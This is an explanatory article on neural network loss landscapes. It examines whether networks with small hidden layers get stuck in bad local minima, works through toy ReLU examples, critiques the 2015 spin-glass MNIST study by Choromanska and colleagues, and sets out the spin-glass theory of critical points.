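# Do Small Hidden Layers Get Stuck in Bad Local Minima? The Loss Landscape of Neural Networks and Width

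## What is a loss landscape, and when is a local minimum bad?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs are. Each choice of weights gives a loss, so we can picture the loss as a surface over all possible choices, called the loss landscape. Training moves downhill on this surface, and a method that only moves downhill can stop in a hollow that is not the lowest one.

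Many people believe that mainly small networks get stuck in bad local minima. The belief goes back to a 2015 paper by Anna Choromanska and colleagues. People usually summarize it by saying that networks with small hidden layers end up in poor valleys, while those with large hidden layers end up in valleys that are almost equally good. Judging that claim requires more exact definitions than the picture of hills and valleys provides.

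### The network, the loss and its critical points

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation. The activation that matters most here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "off" for an input if its weighted sum plus bias is negative, so that it outputs zero, and "dead" if it is off for every input in the data.

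A hidden layer is a layer of neurons between input and output, and its width n is the number of neurons in it. With the biases left out to keep things short, a network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙ·x),

where x is the input, wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. The squared loss on examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) is half the sum of the squared errors (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

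The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight its slope times a small step size. Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Its type depends on the curvature of the loss, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each positive eigenvalue of the Hessian corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves upward, and each negative eigenvalue to one in which it curves downward. The index of a critical point is its number of negative eigenvalues. If the index is at least one, a small step in some direction lowers the loss.

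A saddle point is a critical point from which some directions lead down and others up. For example, the network f(x) = a·w·x, which has no ReLU, has loss ½(aw − 1)² on the single example x = 1, y = 1. At a = w = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. The loss falls if both weights increase slightly and rises if one increases while the other decreases. The Hessian at this point has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the index is one.

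The index can mislead when some eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that deep networks can have saddle points with no strictly negative eigenvalue. For instance, multiplying a third weight into the example gives the loss ½(abw − 1)². Its Hessian at the origin is all zeros, so the index is zero, but raising all three weights together lowers the loss.

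### Local minima and spurious valleys

A local minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) uses the standard definition of a spurious, or "bad", local minimum: one where some other setting of the weights has a lower loss. The definition doesn't specify how much lower, so a spurious minimum can be almost as good as the best one.

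A point in the middle of a flat plateau also counts as a local minimum, because no small step lowers the loss, even if the loss drops sharply just beyond the plateau's edge. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) therefore uses a different notion, the spurious valley. The weight settings with loss at most some level c form a set, and a connected piece of that set is a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. A landscape has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

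Even a network with a single neuron can have a bad local minimum. Take f(x) = max(0, wx) and two examples, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 0.5 at x = −1. With a positive w, the neuron can fit only the example at x = 1, and the best choice, w = 1, gives a loss of 0.125. With a negative w, it can fit only the example at x = −1, and the best choice, w = −0.5, gives a loss of 0.5. To get from w = −0.5 to w = 1, the weight must pass through zero, where the loss is 0.625. So w = −0.5 is a bad local minimum, and gradient descent with small steps from any negative start ends there.

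### A bad minimum that exists at every width

If the data are instead x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 2, the same single neuron max(0, wx) fits them exactly at w = 1, where the loss is zero. For positive w the loss is 2.5·(w − 1)², which is bowl-shaped. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starting at w = 0.2 moves to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, halving its error at each step.

For negative w, the neuron is off on both examples, so the output is 0 and the loss is always ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. Every negative w is therefore a flat bad minimum. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, in its chapter on optimization, that random variation between batches can knock weights out of a local minimum. Stochastic gradient descent does not help here, though, because the gradient is zero on each example separately and so does not vary between batches. Yet the landscape has no spurious valley, because w can increase along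 the plateau to 0 and then to 1 without the loss ever rising. Gradient descent cannot find this path from a negative w.

Next, add n such neurons together, each with its own weight. If even one weight starts positive, gradient descent with small enough steps brings the positive weights to a sum of 1, and the loss goes to zero. Training gets stuck only if all n weights start negative. When the starting weights come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, each is negative with probability one half, so the chance of getting stuck is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is a half for one neuron, about one in a thousand for ten, and about one in a million for twenty. The bad minima still exist at twenty neurons, with the same loss of 2.5, but random starts almost never lead to them.

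Both points hold beyond the toy example. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) proves that in a ReLU regression network with biases, any parameter setting that switches off a whole layer on all the data is a local minimum. The minimum is bad whenever the first layer has at least three neurons and the targets at some input have a different average from the targets overall. Nearly every real dataset meets this second condition. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) shows that a layer of n ReLU neurons with symmetric random weights outputs all zeros on any given nonzero input with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. The probability that the layer is off on every input at once is even lower.

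Depth worsens these odds because each added layer can also fail. For a ten-layer network of width two with zero starting biases, Lu and colleagues' formula gives a probability of 1 − (3/4)⁹, about 92 percent, that a given input produces zero. When they trained such networks to learn |x|, about 90 percent of runs collapsed to a constant, whichever optimiser they used.

Networks can also get stuck without a dead layer. Świrszcz and colleagues gave a five-point dataset on which one live neuron, with a bias and an output weight, fits three points perfectly and does not respond to the other two. This is a local minimum with a summed squared error of 18, but another setting reaches 14. They also used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, to train small ReLU networks on XOR, the four corners of a square with opposite corners sharing a label. Training succeeded in 28 percent of runs with two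 hidden neurons and 97 percent with seven. If dead layers were the only cause of failure, at least three quarters of the two-neuron runs should have succeeded.

### Existing and being reached

How often training ends in a bad minimum depends on the starting weights and the algorithm as well as the loss surface, so a proof that such a minimum exists does not show how likely gradient descent is to reach it. Safran and Shamir state this explicitly about their existence proof, and they ran separate experiments to find out how likely it is.

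The gap between the two can be very large. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examines a known construction in which the number of local minima for a single neuron grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Most of these minima are bad, and a random start is overwhelmingly likely to fall into the basin of a bad one. On the same dataset, a two-layer network with only about log(d) neurons is overwhelmingly likely to start in a basin whose lowest point is a global optimum.

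That result is about where training begins, and they stress that it does not prove gradient descent will get to the bottom. Similarly, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* that the absence of spurious valleys does not mean a local search will find the global minimum efficiently, only that the search is unlikely to get completely stuck. Even that needs checking, since half of all one-neuron runs never move from the plateau described above.

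### Too small, or stuck?

A single neuron max(0, wx) cannot fit both x = 1 and x = −1 when y = 1 for each, because it can be on for only one of them. Its lowest possible loss is 0.5, at w = 1 or w = −1. Both are global minima, so once training reaches either one, it cannot reduce the loss further. The lowest loss that any weights reach at a given width is called the approximation error of that width, which is 0.5 for width one in this example.

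Two neurons fit the data exactly with weights 1 and −1, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. But gradient descent does not always find these weights. If both weights start positive with a sum below 1, it raises them until they sum to 1. The network then fits the example at x = 1 exactly, but it still outputs 0 at x = −1, and no gradient pushes either weight below zero. The loss is 0.5 again. With small random starting weights, half of all runs get stuck this way, counting those in which both weights start negative. With n neurons, the chance of getting stuck is 2 in 2ⁿ.

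So a final loss of 0.5 means "too small" for one neuron and "stuck" for two, and the number alone cannot tell them apart. One has to split it:

final training loss = approximation error of the width + the excess above it.

A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than the lowest loss a network of that width can reach. That lowest loss, the approximation error, can only fall or stay the same as neurons are added, because a wider network can set the output weights of its extra neurons to zero. Final loss therefore tends to fall with width even if no run gets stuck. Whether a layer is small also depends on the function it has to fit. Two neurons are enough for |x| but far too few for a function with fifty bends.

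People also use "bad" to mean two other things. One is high test error, meaning poor performance on examples that were not in the training set. In the earlier dataset, w = 1 is a global minimum with zero training loss. But the network outputs 0 at x = −1, where the correct output is −1 if the rule behind the data is y = x. Better optimization would not fix this, because the training data do not determine the output at x = −1.

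The other is a run that has only slowed down. In the earlier saddle example, ½(aw − 1)², gradient descent from a = w = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.498 in the first forty steps. The run could be mistaken for converged at that point, but the loss is practically zero by step 100.

There is good reason to suspect the same mistake in larger networks. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked weights through training and found that they kept moving a long way through flat regions after the loss appeared to have settled. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020) reports that even algorithms designed to find critical points mostly return points that aren't critical, often ones where the gradient is small but not zero. In the ImageNet and GPT-2 training runs measured for *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods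 for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the loss kept improving while the gradient norm hardly fell, and on ImageNet the norm grew, so those runs were far from any critical point.

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes long channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along a channel, the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions while their input weights become equal. Ordinary training often reaches these channels, and without careful inspection, a network in one appears to be at a flat minimum. In the paper's experiments, losses in the channels were about the same as at ordinary minima, so ending up in one is not especially bad.

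### Teachers, students and two meanings of "overparameterised"

The split above is hard to carry out on real data because nobody knows the approximation error. Researchers avoid this problem with an artificial setting in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the target outputs and a second network, the student, learns to copy it. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) gives the teacher M hidden neurons and the student K. If K = M, the student has exactly as many neurons as it needs. Whenever K is at least M, the approximation error is zero, so any minimum with a positive loss is a bad one. The paper also uses the population loss, which is the average over the whole input distribution instead of a finite training set, so there is no gap between training and test error. In this setting, students with K = M do get stuck at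 positive loss, with some neurons pointing away from the teacher's.

Huang and colleagues call a student overparameterised when it has more neurons than its teacher (K > M). They note that practitioners usually use the word for a network with more parameters than the amount of data calls for. A network can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, with inputs of 100 numbers, a 20-neuron student has 2,000 input weights. If it learns to copy a 10-neuron teacher from a million examples, it is overparameterised by the first definition but far from it by the second. A 50-neuron student that learns from an 80-neuron teacher on 1,000 examples is overparameterised only by the second definition, because it has five times as many weights as examples but too few neurons to be sure of copying the teacher.

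## What did the 2015 study behind the claim measure?

### Small networks before 2015

The suspicion that small networks get stuck is about as old as the standard way of training them. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented backpropagation, which computes the slope of the loss for every weight, and named local minima as its most obvious drawback. In their experience, networks very rarely ended in a minimum much worse than the best one. The exceptions were networks with "just enough connections to perform the task". They explained that a few more connections help because each extra weight adds a dimension to the landscape, which provides ways around barriers.

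The remark about poor local minima in "Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors" (1986) concerns networks that are small for their task. Two hidden units can be enough for some tasks. One network of that size in the paper learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The paper doesn't say how many runs failed, so the remark is only a report of the researchers' experience.

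In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska and colleagues recall that many researchers around 1990 worked with fairly small networks whose training was unreliable. Partly for that reason, the field turned to methods such as kernel machines and boosting, whose loss functions are convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. People who later trained larger networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) noticed that repeated runs ended with very similar performance. Choromanska wrote the paper with Mikael Henaff, Michael Mathieu, Gérard Ben Arous and Yann LeCun, all at New York University, to explain this similarity.

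According to Choromanska and colleagues, the old small networks were unreliable particularly under batch optimization, where every step uses the whole training set. Training algorithms have since changed along with network size, so we can't tell from the old networks' unreliability which change mattered more.

### How strong is the claim?

In the abstract, Choromanska and colleagues write that for small networks "poor quality local minima have nonzero probability of being recovered", meaning that training has some chance of ending in one. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because a one-in-a-million chance is also nonzero. The earlier toy network with twenty neurons fits the description, yet nobody would say that it converges to bad minima. A nonzero chance also doesn't distinguish small networks from large ones, because in the paper's theory bad minima become exponentially rare as networks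 grow but don't vanish at any finite size.

The introduction has a more useful version of the claim, that the probability of finding a bad minimum is nonzero for small networks and falls quickly with size. Testing this would require defining "bad" and reporting the share of runs that end in a bad minimum at each width, but the paper contains no such figures. The wording is stronger still in the results section, which calls getting stuck in poor local minima "a major problem for smaller networks" that gradually matters less as size increases.

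The quotations from the paper vary considerably in strength. None goes as far as the popular claim that small networks generally converge to poor minima, though the last one comes close. The paper does not define "small". The smallest networks in the experiment's main comparison have 25 hidden units, and nobody knows how many units the task requires.

### The MNIST experiment

Choromanska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They shrank each image to 10×10 pixels, so the networks had 100 inputs. Each network had one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units. They drew its starting weights uniformly from the unit cube and trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) using SGD with a decaying learning rate (step size). They report training 1,000 networks, which probably means 1,000 at each width, since the frequency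 axis of one histogram for the 25-unit networks alone runs to 800.

If we assume one output per digit and no biases, each hidden unit adds 110 weights, so the networks range from 2,750 to 55,000 weights.

The supplementary material has a scatter plot for each width, with one point per run. Choromanska and colleagues also drew one for 10 units. The table gives the approximate range of losses on the axes of those plots and the correlation between training and test loss.

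| Hidden units | Training loss | Test loss | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.20–0.25 | not reported |
| 25 | 0.115–0.135 | 0.120–0.145 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.085–0.100 | 0.095–0.110 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.074–0.080 | 0.082–0.094 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.065–0.069 | 0.078–0.084 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.0615–0.0635 | 0.075–0.080 | 0.41 |

Both losses fall as the hidden layer widens, and they vary less between runs. The training losses spread over about 0.02 at 25 units, roughly a sixth of the typical loss at that width, but only about 0.002 at 500 units, where that is 3 percent of the typical loss.

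### Did the runs end at minima?

Training can stop at a saddle point, or simply stop before it is finished. Choromanska and colleagues ran two checks for saddle points.

The researchers computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of each run for networks with 10, 25, 50 and 100 units. They set every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero, then calculated the proportion of all eigenvalues that were negative, which they call the normalized index. This index is zero at a true minimum. All the runs ended at minima or at saddle points with a very low normalized index, on the order of 0.01.

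That is low, but 1 percent of 2,750 weights is still about 27 directions in which the loss curves downward. At 100 units the plotted values stay below about 0.0004, which is four or five directions out of 11,000. Some end points were therefore not local minima in the strict sense, and the paper uses the term somewhat loosely. The cutoff also excludes any negative curvature weaker than 0.001, and the check doesn't cover 250 or 500 units. The loss may drop only slightly along such directions, so the runs didn't necessarily have much further to fall.

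The other check was simulated annealing, which proposes random changes to the weights. It accepts changes that lower the loss and some that raise it, with fewer of the latter as the run goes on. It doesn't use gradients, so it tends not to get stuck at saddle points. On a subset of MNIST, with networks of 2 to 25 hidden units, SGD did at least as well as annealing. The paper concluded that poor saddle points were not a problem in its experiments.

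The comparison is also weak evidence against the claim that small networks get stuck in bad minima. Annealing can climb out of a shallow minimum, so it should have done better than SGD if SGD had regularly left these very small networks in poor minima that annealing could escape. The evidence is weak because random proposals are an inefficient way to search hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which may be why annealing did not do better.

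They also used annealing to test the theory's assumption that most of a network's weights are redundant. When they let each weight take only one of three values between −1 and 1, accuracy dropped by less than 2.5 percent.

### Dividing out the level

The evidence for bad minima in small networks is mainly a histogram of final test losses, with one curve for each width. Wider networks have lower losses, so the raw curves would be at different places on the axis. Choromanska and colleagues found that the average loss at width n roughly follows the formula e^(αn^β), apart from a constant factor. They fitted α and β, then divided each loss by the formula's value at its width. The rescaled curves overlap, and those for wider networks are narrower. They infer from this narrowing that smaller networks get stuck in poor minima.

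Dividing by the fitted curve removes the difference in average loss between widths, leaving only how far each run's loss is from the average for its width. But judging whether a minimum is bad requires the approximation error, which nobody knew for any of these networks.

The histogram would look the same whether the lowest training loss that 25 units can reach is 0.115 or 0.06. If it is 0.115, the best runs found a global minimum, the worst ended 0.02 above it, and most of the difference between 25 and 500 units is approximation error. If it is 0.06, every run ended at about twice the attainable loss, and small networks have a serious training problem.

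A neighbouring histogram probably made the inference look safer than it is. It shows the same kind of experiment on a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, and the paper's theory treats a simplified network as a spin glass. Theory gives a reference level for judging whether a spin glass minimum is poor, but there is no such level for the network, whose curves merely have a similar shape. Choromanska and colleagues also write that the analogy relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions".

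Also, the histogram shows test loss, whereas bad minima are defined by training loss. Choromanska and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns training while their experiments concern generalization, the performance on new examples. Besides the approximation error and the excess above it, test loss includes the gap between test and training loss. At 500 units that gap is about 0.015, several times the spread of the training losses.

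### What the spread does show

The training losses in the scatter plots are more informative than the histogram. If one 25-unit network reaches 0.115, then a run that ends at 0.135 is at least 0.02 above the approximation error, the lowest loss possible at that width. The gap may be larger, because even the best run may not have reached that minimum. Some small networks in this experiment therefore finished with a loss at least about a sixth higher than they could have reached, and the corresponding figure at 500 units is much smaller.

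An excess of this kind may come from slower training rather than a bad minimum, since every network got the same 200 epochs and a shrinking step size. There was already reason to suspect this. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) looked for obstacles along the paths that SGD takes and found no evidence that local minima or saddle points slowed it. They suspected that noisy gradient estimates and poor conditioning did. Poor conditioning means that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, so no single step size suits them all.

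The differences between widths suggest approximation error, meaning that the narrower networks were too small to fit the data as well. The best 25-unit runs ended at about 0.115, and the worst 50-unit runs at about 0.100. If bad minima were the main reason for the difference, at least a few of the thousand narrower runs would be expected to match the wider ones, and none did. This isn't conclusive, since a landscape could be bad enough to trap every run, but it makes network size a better guess than bad minima for most of the gap between 25 and 50 units.

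A final loss alone can't prove that a run is stuck in a poor local minimum. When Safran and Shamir set out to show that bad minima exist, they trained networks on a task where zero loss was attainable and looked for end points where the loss was well above zero, the gradient was almost zero and every eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive. They then had a computer verify these conditions in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. Of the three conditions, Choromanska and colleagues checked only the curvature, more loosely and at some of the widths. Their purpose was to describe many ordinary runs, but calling an end point a poor local minimum requires all three conditions.

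The most important thing missing from the 2015 study is the lowest loss the small network could reach. Other researchers have chosen tasks that the small network can solve, so that this loss is known. In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018), the smaller network can represent a version of XOR exactly, yet after gradient descent it gets at least one input pattern wrong with probability at least 0.75. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) follows individual training paths of a tiny network. Some reach zero loss and another stops at about 0.25, so approximation error can't explain the failure.

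### Training loss and test loss

The paper's last result, in the table's final column, is the Pearson correlation between training loss and test loss. A value of 1 would mean that test loss rises in a straight line with training loss, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The correlation falls from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500. Choromanska and colleagues conclude that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of limited use for improving performance on new data.

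Part of this fall in correlation is probably due to the narrower range of training losses in wider networks. Between 25 and 500 units, that range shrinks about tenfold, while the range of test losses shrinks only about fivefold. When runs barely differ in training loss, those differences can't account for much of the variation in test loss, so the correlation drops even if the relation between the two losses stays the same.

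The conclusion is still sensible in practice for the wide networks, because picking the lowest run gains little if they all end within 0.002 of each other in training loss. But the correlations don't support the paper's further suggestion that reaching the global minimum may lead to overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones). They are positive at every width, so runs with lower training loss tended to have lower test loss. No run is known to have reached a global minimum, so the experiment doesn't show what happens there.

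The experiment supports a narrower finding, that on small MNIST images, with one hidden layer and this training recipe, the random start affects the result more in a narrow network than in a wide one. For someone with a 25-unit network, the advice is to train it several times and keep the best. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe this practice with small networks, where their author used the one that did best in cross-validation, a test on held-out data. The author's intuition is that larger networks have many more parameter settings with low loss, which makes a good one easier to find, though the author adds that rigorous statements about this are difficult.

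### How the claim hardened

Some later accounts describe the 2015 study carefully. The 2020 review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* describes it as an analogy backed by numerical evidence and credits it with the early suggestion that the landscape of larger networks "might be simpler" than that of smaller ones.

Teaching material tends to state the claim more firmly than the 2015 paper. Stanford's notes for the course CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, say that small networks are harder to train by gradient descent because many of their relatively few local minima are bad and "easier to converge to". The paper's abstract says only that the chance of reaching such a minimum is not zero, while the notes treat it as the typical outcome and present it as a reason to choose larger networks.

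In *Characterizing the loss surface*, particle1331's online notes make a milder mistake. They correctly report that test losses vary less between runs as networks grow, but treat this as a sign that the local minima themselves become equivalent. The runs would have similar losses if that were true, but also if they had all slowed down at about the same height on the loss surface.

*Application of Deep Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Oilfield Equipment* (2023) states that poor local minima are a major problem "only for shallow networks" and presents the three hypotheses from the 2015 paper's introduction as empirically verified. "Shallow" refers to the number of layers, but the 2015 paper was about network size. Every MNIST network in its experiment had exactly one hidden layer, so the experiment did not compare shallow networks with deep ones.

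## Does the spin-glass argument explain why larger networks do better?

In addition to the MNIST runs, Choromanska and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect poor minima in small networks and good ones in large networks. They modeled a simplified network as a spin glass, building on an older idea that in random functions of many variables, critical points with a high loss are almost always saddles.

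### Why high-loss critical points tend to be saddles

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that training slows down mainly because of saddle points rather than poor local minima. A random function of one variable has many minima and maxima and practically no saddles. With N variables, a critical point is a minimum when all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If the signs were independent coin flips, the chance of this would be 1 in 2ᴺ, about one in a thousand for ten variables and one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

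The coin flips leave out the loss, which strongly affects how many eigenvalues are negative. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a 2007 result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions. At a critical point of such a function, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are distributed in the shape of a semicircle, whose centre moves to the right as the loss falls. If the semicircle has radius 1, half of the eigenvalues are negative when its centre is at 0, about 20 percent when it is at 0.5, and none when it is beyond 1. Critical points far above the global minimum therefore have many downhill directions, and those with none have a loss close to the lowest possible.

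At high loss the semicircle also includes zero, so many directions are nearly flat. Gradient descent crosses such a plateau slowly, so it can look stuck.

To test whether this holds for neural networks, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They looked for critical points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. Points with higher loss did have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle.

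*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* casts doubt on that test. On a small network trained on MNIST, only 14 percent of runs of a similar method ended at a likely critical point. Another 28 percent ended where the gradient was not zero but the method could not make progress. The index rose with loss in the same way at points that were not critical, so the 2014 curve may not describe critical points.

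Even if the argument holds for networks, it is about the number of weights, and a network with few neurons can still have many weights. The 25-unit MNIST networks had about 2,750 weights. By the random-function argument, high-loss minima should already be extremely rare at that size.

### From a network to a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues had an analogy between networks and random functions. Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the connection.

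Their derivation starts with an exact rewriting. The output of a ReLU network without biases is a sum over all paths that lead from an input through the layers to the output:

output = sum over paths of X · A · w⁽¹⁾ · w⁽²⁾ ⋯ w⁽ᴴ⁾.

X is the input value at the start of the path, the w's are the weights along it, and A is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. H is the number of layers of weights, which is one more than the number of hidden layers. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2,500 paths with two weights each.

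The rest of the derivation depends on assumptions, including one about the inputs. In the real network, 25 paths start at each pixel and share its value. The model replaces these shared values with an independent random number for each path, drawn from a normal distribution, so 100 pixel values become 2,500 numbers.

The model also assumes that every path is on with the same probability ρ, regardless of the input. Averaging over this randomness replaces A with the constant ρ, which removes the ReLU from the formula.

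The redundancy assumption is that a network would work about as well if its connections shared a much smaller set of distinct weights. The model has Λ distinct weights, where Λ is the H-th root of the product of all layer widths, including the input and output layers. Under the uniformity assumption, these weights are spread evenly over the network, so each ordered combination of H weights occurs on equally many paths. There are Λᴴ combinations and, by the definition of Λ, the same number of paths, so each combination occurs exactly once.

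For the 25-unit network above, Λ is √2,500 = 50, so the model keeps 2 percent of the network's 2,525 weights. With 500 hidden units, Λ is about 224 out of 50,500 weights, or less than half a percent. Choromanska and colleagues justify this reduction with earlier findings that up to 95 percent of the weights in a large network are redundant, but the model requires 98 percent to be redundant with 25 units and more than 99.5 percent with 500.

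The last assumption about the weights fixes their average square, so they lie on a sphere. What remains is the loss. For the absolute error, the model sets the right answers to S or −S, where S is the largest output that any weights can produce. The network can then never overshoot, and the absolute value can be dropped. For the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − label × output), another independent coin flip replaces the maximum. In both cases, apart from constants, the loss becomes

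L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · sum over all i₁, …, i_H of X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H), with (w₁² + … + w_Λ²)/Λ = 1.

This formula is the energy of the spherical H-spin glass in physics. The weights correspond to the magnet's spins, and the X's are the random strengths of the interactions among groups of H spins.

### The band of good minima

Five years earlier, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, had worked out where the critical points of this function lie. Their method makes the semicircle argument exact. At a critical point with loss −ΛE, the eigenvalues of the Hessian fill a semicircle from −2√(H(H−1)) to 2√(H(H−1)), shifted to the right by HE, if we leave out a common factor. They are all positive only if HE is larger than 2√(H(H−1)), which gives the threshold

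E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H).

Critical points above −ΛE∞ have negative eigenvalues, and the number of these eigenvalues grows with Λ. The probability that any local minimum lies clearly above this level shrinks faster than exponentially, roughly like e^(−cΛ²) for some constant c.

The lower limit comes from counting. The expected number of critical points with a loss below Λu grows like e^(ΛΘ(u)), where Θ is an explicit function, and a similar formula counts only the minima. Where the exponent for minima is negative, there are almost certainly none. For H = 3 and a loss of −ΛE inside the band, that exponent is

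½ ln 2 − E²/8 − I(E), where I(E) = E√(E² − E∞²)/E∞² − ln((E + √(E² − E∞²))/E∞).

With E∞ = 1.633, setting E = 1.657 gives 0.3466 − 0.3432 − 0.0034 = 0. The paper calls this value of E "E₀", so the lowest possible loss is about −ΛE₀ = −1.657Λ. However, Auffinger and colleagues proved that the global minimum reaches −ΛE₀ only for even H ≥ 4. For H = 3, they proved only that it is no lower.

All critical points whose index stays bounded as Λ grows lie between −ΛE₀ and −ΛE∞. They form layers within this band. The lowest contains only minima, the next also contains saddles of index one, and so on.

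For H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, the leading terms give about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points in total and roughly 560,000 minima. A typical point on the sphere has a loss near zero, give or take about 32, while the minima lie between −1,657 and −1,633. Descending from a typical point to any of these minima achieves more than 98 percent of the possible reduction in loss, so it hardly matters which one the descent finds.

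The 98 percent figure depends on depth, which people often overlook when they quote the result. The table gives the two limits for several values of H, along with the width of the band as a share of the distance from zero to the bottom.

| H | Hidden layers | E∞ | E₀ | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 3% |
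| 10 | 9 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 11% |

With nine hidden layers, a minimum at the top of the band misses about a ninth of the possible improvement, however large the network is. So the theory doesn't imply that all minima of large networks are almost equally good at every depth.

### Where does descent stop?

The theorems count critical points but don't establish which one gradient descent finds. The review *Perspective* (2017) notes that a descent from a random start most likely ends near −ΛE∞, where the minima are most numerous. According to *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022), the energy approaches this threshold slowly, and the gap shrinks as t^(−2/3), where t is time.

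This behaviour is special to the pure model, in which every term multiplies the same number of spins. In mixed models, whose terms multiply different numbers of spins, gradient descent can end at an energy well away from the threshold, as the simulations in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) show. A network with biases would correspond to a mixed model, because a path that starts at a bias in a later layer passes through fewer weights.

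Large numbers of bad minima don't necessarily stop gradient descent either. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) discusses problems of recovering a hidden signal from noisy data, where gradient descent can succeed even when the landscape has exponentially many spurious minima.

The evidence about small systems comes from simulations, because the theorems describe the limit of large Λ. In *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes*, Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) ran gradient descent on the H = 3 spin glass 5,000 times for each size. Small systems got trapped at high and widely scattered energies, while large ones stopped in a narrow range just above −1.633Λ. Choromanska and colleagues found the same pattern for Λ between 25 and 500. These simulations are the closest the argument comes to showing that small networks get stuck, although some of the gap at Λ = 25 may be because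 −1.633 is the value for infinitely large systems and a small glass can have a different lowest energy.

### With one hidden layer, the theory predicts no bad minima

All the MNIST networks in the 2015 paper's main comparison had one hidden layer, so H = 2. The formula then contains only products of two weights, and a function of that form can be analysed completely at any size.

For two weights on the circle w₁² + w₂² = 2 with the loss w₁w₂, the critical points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the loss is 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where it is −1. The last two are the only minima, and both are global.

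The same happens with Λ weights. The loss is a quadratic form, w·Mw for a random symmetric matrix M, and its critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of M and their negatives, 2Λ in all. At the eigenvector with the k-th smallest eigenvalue, moving toward any of the k − 1 eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues lowers the loss, so the index is k − 1. Only the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue and its negative have index zero, and they have the same loss, so there are no bad minima for any Λ.

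The general formulas agree, since E∞ and E₀ both equal √2 when H = 2, so the band has no width. Auffinger and colleagues call this case "rather trivial" and set it aside in a remark. Choromanska and colleagues state their counting theorem for all H ≥ 2 but don't mention that a band with many minima requires H ≥ 3.

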